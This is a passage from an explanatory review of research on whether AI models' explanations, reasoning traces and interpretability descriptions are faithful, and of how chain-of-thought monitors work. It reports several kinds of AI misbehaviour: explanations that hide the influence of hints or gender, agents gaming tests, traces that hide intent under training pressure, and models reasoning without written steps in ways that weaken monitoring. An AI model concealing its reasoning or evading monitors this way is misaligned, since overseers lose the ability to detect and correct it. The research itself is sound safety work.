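The explanations of common-sense answers look best in the first column and worst in the second. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most insertions whether or not these affected the answer.

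The correlation is also flawed because it depends on how many insertions change the answer, as Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2025. In the first example, the model mentioned 60% of the insertions that mattered and 20% of those that didn't. If only 5 of the 100 insertions had changed the answer, the same two rates would have given a correlation of 0.21 instead of 0.36. This is a practical problem because random insertions seldom change an answer.

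Their alternative, F-AUROC, uses only the two rates. It measures how well a mention separates insertions that mattered from those that didn't, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The example scores 0.70 regardless of how many answers change. Testers can also ask the model for both concise and comprehensive explanations and combine the results, so a model doesn't lose points just for being brief or wordy.

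Across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations by all of these measures. But the tests insert only single adjectives and adverbs, and they count any mention of the inserted word in the explanation, even "The word *blue* is irrelevant here".

### Changing a whole concept

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's explanations reflect the influence of concepts such as an applicant's age or gender. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age but never gender.

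The full method has five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and plausible alternatives for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The explained model answers every version several times. A concept's *causal effect* is the average difference between the answers to the changed questions and the answers to the original.
4. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as an influence.
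5. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between the causal effects and these mention rates.

Matton and colleagues measure the difference in step 3 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the nursing applicants, it is

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

Gender therefore had an effect of 0.42 and a mention rate of zero. Most questions contain only a few concepts, and repeated answers cost money, so the researchers estimate the effects for a whole dataset at once, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size.

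They applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. On questions about social stereotypes, the explanations hid the influence of social bias and of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence affected the answer. These patterns are more useful to a developer than a single score. For example, a developer who knows that explanations hide the effect of gender can check the model for gender bias.

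The method depends on the second model's edits, and changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied it to medical records, one edit changed a patient's age to between 30 and 39 but left in the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. The model's answer about such a patient is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. The score also doesn't account for direction, so an explanation that cites age as an advantage gets full credit even if age counted against the applicant.

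### Using the explanation to predict new answers

Another approach is counterfactual simulation, in which an observer predicts the model's answer to a related question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models' explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, calling it *counterfactual simulatability*.

The choice of related question is important. In one of their examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. The explanation does not mention this, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was unfaithful.

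Chen and colleagues measured only how accurate predictions were with the explanation, without the control condition that tests with people need.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to tasks where the model writes free text. Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, so the tester has to choose something narrower for an observer to predict. For example, the observer might read a model's explanation of how it summarises news and predict whether its summary of a new article will include the number of casualties. The result depends on which details the tester chooses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which uses only questions with two possible answers, describes extending its measure to free text as an open problem.

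That 2026 study is the largest test of this kind on recent models, covering 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven existing datasets. In six of the datasets, the model has to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains computer-generated dilemmas for self-driving cars.

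The two people in a pair differ in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Both come from the dataset, so the researchers did not have to invent edits that might create an impossible patient. (The employee records are artificial, but the other five sets describe real people.)

For each pair, the explained model answers the first question and explains its answer. A second model, the *predictor*, sees the answer and guesses how the explained model will answer the second question. It makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. The researchers used five predictors, averaged their accuracy, and calculated the *normalized simulatability gain*:

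gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the predictors' errors. Dividing by the original error rate makes gains comparable across models, even when some models' answers are easier to predict than others'.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which closed 35% of the gap. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest gain, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the highest. The paper suggests that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. That could partly reconcile its results with the steady improvement that Siegel and colleagues found, since their sample included many weaker models.

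The gain also varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by all four Gemma models made the predictors less accurate, and Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%. A good average can therefore hide a type of question on which a model's explanations make predictions worse.

### Highly misleading explanations

In the study, an explanation is *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. About 15% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models tested. These figures may overstate the harm, because an explanation can meet this definition even if all five predictors would have guessed wrong without it.

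In one example, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either go straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight. Claude cited a principle of not taking active measures that cause direct harm, and GPT-5.2 likewise argued against deliberately steering into pedestrians.

When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve. Their choices killed the men in both versions, but based on their explanations, the car would have gone straight on each time. This looks like the nursing example again, with gender affecting the answer and the explanation giving a more respectable reason. But each model answered each question only once, so chance could have played some part.

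Hidden social bias does not seem to explain most of the failures. In the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in race, sex or age. They were more likely to be misleading when the people differed in education or occupation, which are clearly relevant to income and not embarrassing to mention. The models may just be bad at describing how they weigh such factors. There were exceptions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married, and its explanation relied mainly on her managerial job. It predicted a low income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job.

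Randomness accounts for part of the remaining error. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, its answers can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that the best possible predictor would reach a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured.

### From prediction to faithfulness

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. However, an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random but useful highlights showed.

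The study itself contains the best evidence for caution. The researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The substitute had no access to the explained model, so it could not report that model's reasons except by coincidence. Even so, its explanations gave about nine tenths of the original gain:

| Family of the explained model | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
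|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One possible reason is that different models decide in similar ways, so one model's explanation is often true of another. If the models all treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease, any of them can give that explanation for another's answer.

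Another possibility is that explanations correct the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the explained model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer sound well supported, even if the explanation is false. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and benefited less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for Qwen3-32B.

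The measure can also miss a faithful explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that the two outcomes were equivalent and it had picked one arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but gave a predictor no useful information. Testers could check by asking the same question many times and seeing whether the choices split evenly.

A positive gain is therefore good evidence that explanations contain accurate information about how a model behaves on similar inputs, but weak evidence that they describe how the model reached a particular answer. Knowing how it behaves on similar inputs may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how a model would treat a slightly older patient, but it is not enough for someone who suspects a model of concealing its reasons. The study did not test models with any clear incentive to conceal their reasons.

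### Do models know their own reasons?

The last column of the table shows the part of the gain that only self-explanations provide. It is small but positive for all five families, even when the substitute explanations came from stronger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer cannot get from the model's inputs and outputs.

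In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, and Claude on her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. A second employee had been at the company longer and had more education. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated both models' answers about the second employee when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

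Some of the advantage could come from reasoning traces, since a model may be able to draw on its own trace when it writes an explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not write such traces, also had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

Herrewijnen and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that a model has any separate access to the computation behind its answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, which makes it harder to separate the decision from its explanation. They support these claims with argument rather than a new experiment.

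The two positions can be reconciled, because a model does not need to observe its own computation to explain itself slightly better than a stranger could. The learned associations that lead Claude to weigh salary when it predicts resignations may also lead it to mention salary when it writes about them. Similarly, someone who grew up in the same household as you might explain your choices better than a stranger could.

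The experiment can't rule out that the advantage of self-explanations comes from similarity between models rather than self-knowledge, because all the substitute explanations came from other model families. A useful next test would use explanations from a close relative of the explained model, such as a copy with slightly different training. If those explanations worked just as well, similarity would account for the advantage. For now, the evidence supports a small advantage for self-explanations but does not establish introspection.

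### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If models do not reliably report what affects their answers, developers could try to train them to do so. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted either random words or hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into the prompts.

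The researchers first tested whether the models could tell when an insertion had changed their answer. Before training, they barely could, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.11 for their yes-or-no judgements. This is further evidence against strong self-knowledge, at least in small models. Training on the correct judgements raised the correlation for random words to about 0.54 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. But when the researchers asked the trained models to explain their answers, the models still didn't mention the words that had influenced those answers.

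The second method was reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model could not do well by mentioning every insertion or none. The binary correlation for random words rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

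The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, which may be a copying error. The trained models did not copy noticeably more of the question, which would have been one way to cheat. Their explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, and may leave out context that a reader needs.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but only weakly to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with random words. Training a model to disclose one kind of influence therefore doesn't guarantee that it will disclose others.

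Cheah and colleagues did not run the trained models through CC-SHAP, the concept test or the prediction test, so it is unknown whether the models' explanations would score better on those. Before training, they labelled which insertions mattered, and they did not update the labels as the models changed. As they acknowledge, some of the improvement may have come from answers shifting to fit the old labels, and they did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks.

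Ordinary training may help too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured the gain at successive training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The gain stayed flat or fell while the models learned to continue text, then generally rose as developers trained them to act as assistants and solve problems, even though none of that training rewarded faithful explanations. This result comes from only one family of models, and the prediction test cannot show whether the later versions reported their reasons more accurately or just wrote explanations that were easier for predictors to use.

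## Does a written chain of reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reasoning trace can influence the answer that follows it, and researchers have two main ways of checking whether it did. In hint tests, they add something to the prompt that could influence the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In corruption tests, they damage the trace and check whether the answer changes.

### Hint tests

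In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by an authority figure or a pattern in the correct options of the worked examples. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features shifted models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

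Those models wrote out steps only because a prompt told them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long traces by default. Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

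Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, from nine developers or model families. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer. There were 498 questions, on academic subjects and graduate-level science.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to that option.
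4. For influential hints only, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

From 41,832 model runs, Young collected 10,276 cases in which a hint in the text had changed the answer. Young then used two automated methods to judge the traces. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 classified each trace by whether it depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program accepted any trace that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to three other LLM judges.

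| Hint in the prompt | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to keywords and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
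| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

Young concludes from the Sonnet column that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, and most likely to acknowledge breaking rules. But the professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in that column and the highest in the other column. This is probably because the models nearly always mentioned the professor in their traces but often didn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model might note the opinion, claim to work the problem out independently, and arrive at the professor's answer anyway. Whether that counts as acknowledgement depends on what the tester wants to know.

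The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Sonnet's rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by Sonnet's rates, at 68.3%, but first by keywords, at 98.9%. Model size explained almost none of the variation in Sonnet's rates.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed between the tests. The rate from a hint test therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

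Some acknowledgements could be missing because the answer switched by chance and not because of the hint. Young also tried moving the wrong option to the top of the list, which switched only 186 answers, or about 3% of runs. If any small change to the prompt would have switched 3% of answers to the wrong option, those accidental switches would make up almost 30% of the cases for the earlier-conversation hint, but only 6% for the stolen answer key. The hint would not have influenced those answers, so there would be no influence to acknowledge in the trace, and the 35.5% in the first row may be too low.

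Traces may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its traces acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A hint that conflicts with the model's own working gives the model something to discuss, while a correct hint can go unmentioned. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the rates in that study may be a poor guide to how often traces mention helpful hints.

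Readers who see only the final reply are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the traces and none of the replies did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning even if the model weren't suppressing anything.

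### Damaging the trace

Lanham and colleagues took the other approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They changed the trace itself in four ways:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | Whether the later steps made a difference |
| Put a mistake into a step and let the model continue | Whether the answer follows from the steps |
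| Reword the trace | Whether the particular wording matters, beyond its meaning |
| Replace the trace with meaningless filler | Whether the extra room for computation helps, without the content |

Suppose a model must calculate the price of 12 pens at $2 for a pack of three. Its trace reads, "12 pens make 4 packs. 4 packs cost $8." A tester changes "4 packs" to "5 packs" in the first sentence and lets the model continue from there. If the model now answers $10, the written step affected the answer. If it still answers $8, the step seems to have made no difference.

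Lanham and colleagues found that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied substantially between tasks. Faithfulness in this sense therefore depends partly on the task, and a result for arithmetic may not hold for legal questions.

Deleting a fact from the written trace doesn't remove it from the model's weights. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek et al., 2025) addresses this by adjusting the weights so that the model unlearns the content of one step, then checking whether its answer changes. If a model works out which country the Eiffel Tower is in using the fact that the tower is in Paris, unlearning that fact should disrupt the answer, even if the model never needed to write the step down.

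The results of unlearning can be hard to interpret. Related facts share weights, so unlearning one can damage others, and the answer may change because of that damage. An unchanged answer may only mean that the unlearning was incomplete. Testers therefore need to check that the model has lost the step's content and can still answer unrelated questions.

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) corrupts steps to measure whether the steps in a trace follow from one another. It takes the first part of a trace and has a model continue it with a deliberate error, such as dividing by the wrong side of a triangle. A language model then compares the corrupted continuation with the original. The more often it prefers the original, the higher the trace's "intra-chain faithfulness". But just as a student can copy an answer and then write a flawless derivation, a trace could score perfectly and still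 have played no part in producing the answer.

### Decoration, or one route among several?

Like deletion tests on prompts, corruption tests show whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, but not whether it used it. If the answer stays the same after a tester corrupts the trace, the model may not have used the trace the first time, or it may have used it and then reached the answer another way once the trace was damaged. In the pens example, the model could correct the false step that 12 divided by 3 is 5.

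A trace can fail a hint test even if its written steps produced the answer. Suppose the prompt says that a professor recommends option C. In its trace, the model never mentions the professor, but it examines C first, resolves every doubt in C's favour, and picks it. These steps may well have produced the answer, and corrupting them might change it. The trace would then correctly pass a corruption test, but it would also correctly fail a hint test because it leaves out why the steps favoured C.

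In the earlier notation, x is the question, r is the trace and y is the answer. When a hint h is added, the model draws its trace from p(r | x, h) and its answer from p(y | x, h, r), so the hint can change the trace, change the answer directly, or do both. To separate these effects, a tester could take a trace written with the hint and give it to the same model with the hint removed. If the model still picks C, the hint's influence is in the written steps, and a careful reader might notice the bias. If the model returns to its original answer, the hint probably acted outside the trace, where reading the steps would not reveal it.

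Traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task, according to a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues described by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One reason to expect this is that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing intermediate steps, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out. Many multiple-choice questions don't require a long sequence, so hint tests on them may be a poor guide to how faithful traces are on harder tasks.

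One way to remove the doubt is to have something other than the model compute the answer. Young describes a framework by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates the question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. We then know that the program produced the answer, but we still don't know why the model wrote that program instead of another. The method also works only for questions that can be expressed as code.

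### Giving the trace to another model

Traces can also influence models that did not write them. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave one model's trace to a second model in place of its own, then let the second model answer. Another language model first removed any explicit statements of the answer from the trace so that the second model could not simply copy it.

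Sharing reasoning traces raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66% on 100 medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes. Some of this agreement was on wrong answers. On puzzles in which models had to infer a rule from examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%.

A weak model's trace could lower a stronger model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own trace but 24% with the smallest model's trace. Good traces improved accuracy. OpenThinker-7B went from 24% to 44% when it received GPT-OSS-20B's trace.

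The five models averaged 32% on the calculations with their own traces and 29% with no trace, so the traces hardly improved accuracy. Yet replacing them changed many answers. A trace can therefore strongly affect an answer even when the model would have done about as well without it. The effect may be smaller for a model's own trace. Also, in a calculation, the model can infer the result from the last intermediate number even after the stated answer is removed.

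Pal and colleagues present transfer as related to faithfulness, not as a measure of it. A trace that leads five models to the same answer communicates a line of reasoning well, but the model that wrote it could still have reached the answer some other way. Transfer is closer to usefulness, and perhaps to plausibility. In a survey of 15 computer science and healthcare researchers, traces that produced more agreement among models also tended to be rated clearer, although the comparison covered only four sources of traces.

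Further training can make a model's traces lead other models to the same answer more often without making their answers more accurate. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the medical calculations. Afterwards, other models that read its traces agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. For a second model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

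### From complete to monitorable

A developer who supervises an AI agent may need to know only whether it is, for example, writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and not need a full account of how it reached each decision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a reasoning trace, the criterion is whether a reader can use it to detect a given behaviour.

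In some ways, this standard is less demanding than faithfulness. A trace that contains "the tests only check three inputs, so I'll return those three values" exposes the behaviour, even if the rest of the trace is irrelevant. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful traces can still be very informative for monitoring. The standard can also be more demanding. Young reports that Meek and colleagues found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because their traces leave out key factors.

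OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) proposes three types of test:

- *Intervention* tests make a controlled change to the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the reader can detect its effect on the model's reasoning.
- *Process* tests use problems with known solution paths and check whether the trace reveals a valid one.
- *Outcome-property* tests check whether the reader can predict something about the output, such as whether the code games its tests.

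The reader is usually another language model. Its score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the reader flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the reader does not flag. Suppose a reader flags 80 of 100 traces in which an agent gamed its tests and 10 of 100 in which it did not. The score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A reader that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

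The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so different tests can be compared, but this can make a monitor look more practical than it is. If agents gamed the tests in only one in 1,000 tasks, the same reader would miss a fifth of those cases and raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

Accidental changes also affect intervention tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released much of OpenAI's test data and added a filtering method that makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

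Monitorability is a form of usefulness because it measures what a reader can do with a trace. It therefore depends on the reader, the behaviour and the alternatives available. A strong model may be able to monitor a trace that baffles a person. The natural control is a reader who sees only the agent's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* found the leading models of the time generally but not perfectly monitorable, with longer traces usually easier to monitor. A reader can even be weaker than the model it checks, as when GPT-4o successfully monitored the stronger o3-mini in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025).

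### What happens when training penalises the trace

If developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect in traces, a clean trace may no longer indicate good behaviour. *CoT Monitoring* tried such a penalty by including the reader's verdict in the training reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and better behaved, but under enough pressure they learned to write traces that hid their intent, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

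Google published figures for a similar effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

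If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46, and the openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to about 80. The 61% fall therefore seems to mean that the model wrote much less about its shortcuts, even where it still disclosed them, not that it used or disclosed 61% fewer. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the traces, disclosure stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single small experiment.

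Accidentally grading reasoning traces during training has not always had a visible effect. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had done this with several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026), Anthropic reported a similar error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward during training of Claude Mythos. The harm probably depends on how strongly the reward favours a cleaner trace.

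Training can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains a model to keep as much information about its output as possible in the trace, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will look for. This substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped readers predict the behaviour of unaltered models on three safety benchmarks. Leaving the behaviour unspecified matters because, as with self-explanations, training a model to disclose one kind of influence may not make it disclose others.

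### Reasoning that models no longer write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable traces a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Evidence from late 2026 supports the claim that this opportunity is fragile, even when training does not penalize the trace.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect indicators: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its trace contains when told to. Performance without a trace improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower *perplexity*, meaning the model predicted text better after its initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace.

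The finding on reinforcement learning differs from earlier results. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their traces and that more training after the initial stage quickly reduced that control. Wang and colleagues call both indicators imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) presents further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, it is a problem for developers, because lower perplexity is one of their main aims in the first stage of training.

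The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 after testing models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

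This measures what a model can do without a trace, not how often it leaves out its reasoning when it is free to write. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes more direct evidence from OpenAI's own tests, which found that Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The argument that a model must write down its reasoning on hard problems still applies, but only to problems it cannot solve without a trace, and models can now solve harder problems without one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer architectures that need written steps for long reasoning until methods for examining a model's internals offer similar insight.

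## How are descriptions of a model's internal parts scored?

Reasoning traces show only what a model writes down, so researchers also look inside the model. A language model contains many *neurons*, small units that each turn incoming numbers into one outgoing number. This number, the neuron's *activation*, changes with every token the model reads. A *feature* is a pattern across many neurons that researchers extract, hoping it has a clearer meaning than any single neuron.

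A researcher might describe a neuron as "responds to names of rivers". Models have too many neurons and features for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a second language model write the descriptions and need an automatic way to score them.

### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Their method has three steps:

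1. Show GPT-4 passages on which the neuron was active, along with the activations, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and a passage without activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the *simulation score*.

Suppose a neuron reads the five words "The Danube leaves Vienna quietly", and two descriptions compete to explain it (all figures are invented):

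| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "names of rivers" | Predicted from "names of places" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danube | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vienna | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| quietly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the actual activations, p for the predictions and bars for averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

For "names of rivers" the correlation is 66 / √(61.2 × 80) = 0.94, and for "names of places" it is 57.6 / √(61.2 × 76.8) = 0.84. Both scores are high, although the first description misses the activation on "Vienna" and the second overestimates it. Most activations are zero, so a description that gets the one large value right will score well. Correlation also ignores scale, so the first description would still score 0.94 if it predicted 1 for "Danube" instead of 10.

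Just over 1,000 of the descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short sentence fits them. A low score can therefore mean either a bad description or a neuron that can't be described simply.

Researchers now mostly describe features instead of neurons. They extract features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which descriptions of such features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons.

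### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so simulation takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler questions about whether a feature is active, not how strongly. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a mix of passages, then tries to pick out those that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether those words activated the feature.

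Fuzzing and detection can give the same description different scores. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, and the description is "the word 'bank'". Fuzzing will give it a good score, because marks on "bank" are right and marks on other words are wrong. Detection will expose the mistake only if the inactive passages include some that use "bank" in the financial sense, and few will if they are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

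Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs an estimated $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. The cheaper methods don't seem to be worse. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

With detection, researchers can also measure precision (the share of passages fitting the description that activate the feature) and recall (the share of activating passages that fit the description). Descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations tended to be precise but to miss weaker activations. Descriptions written from a sample of all strengths covered more but were sometimes too broad. Testers who score descriptions only on the strongest activations will not notice when a narrow description misses the weaker ones.

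*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, under which a neuron should activate on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest simulation scores had a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.
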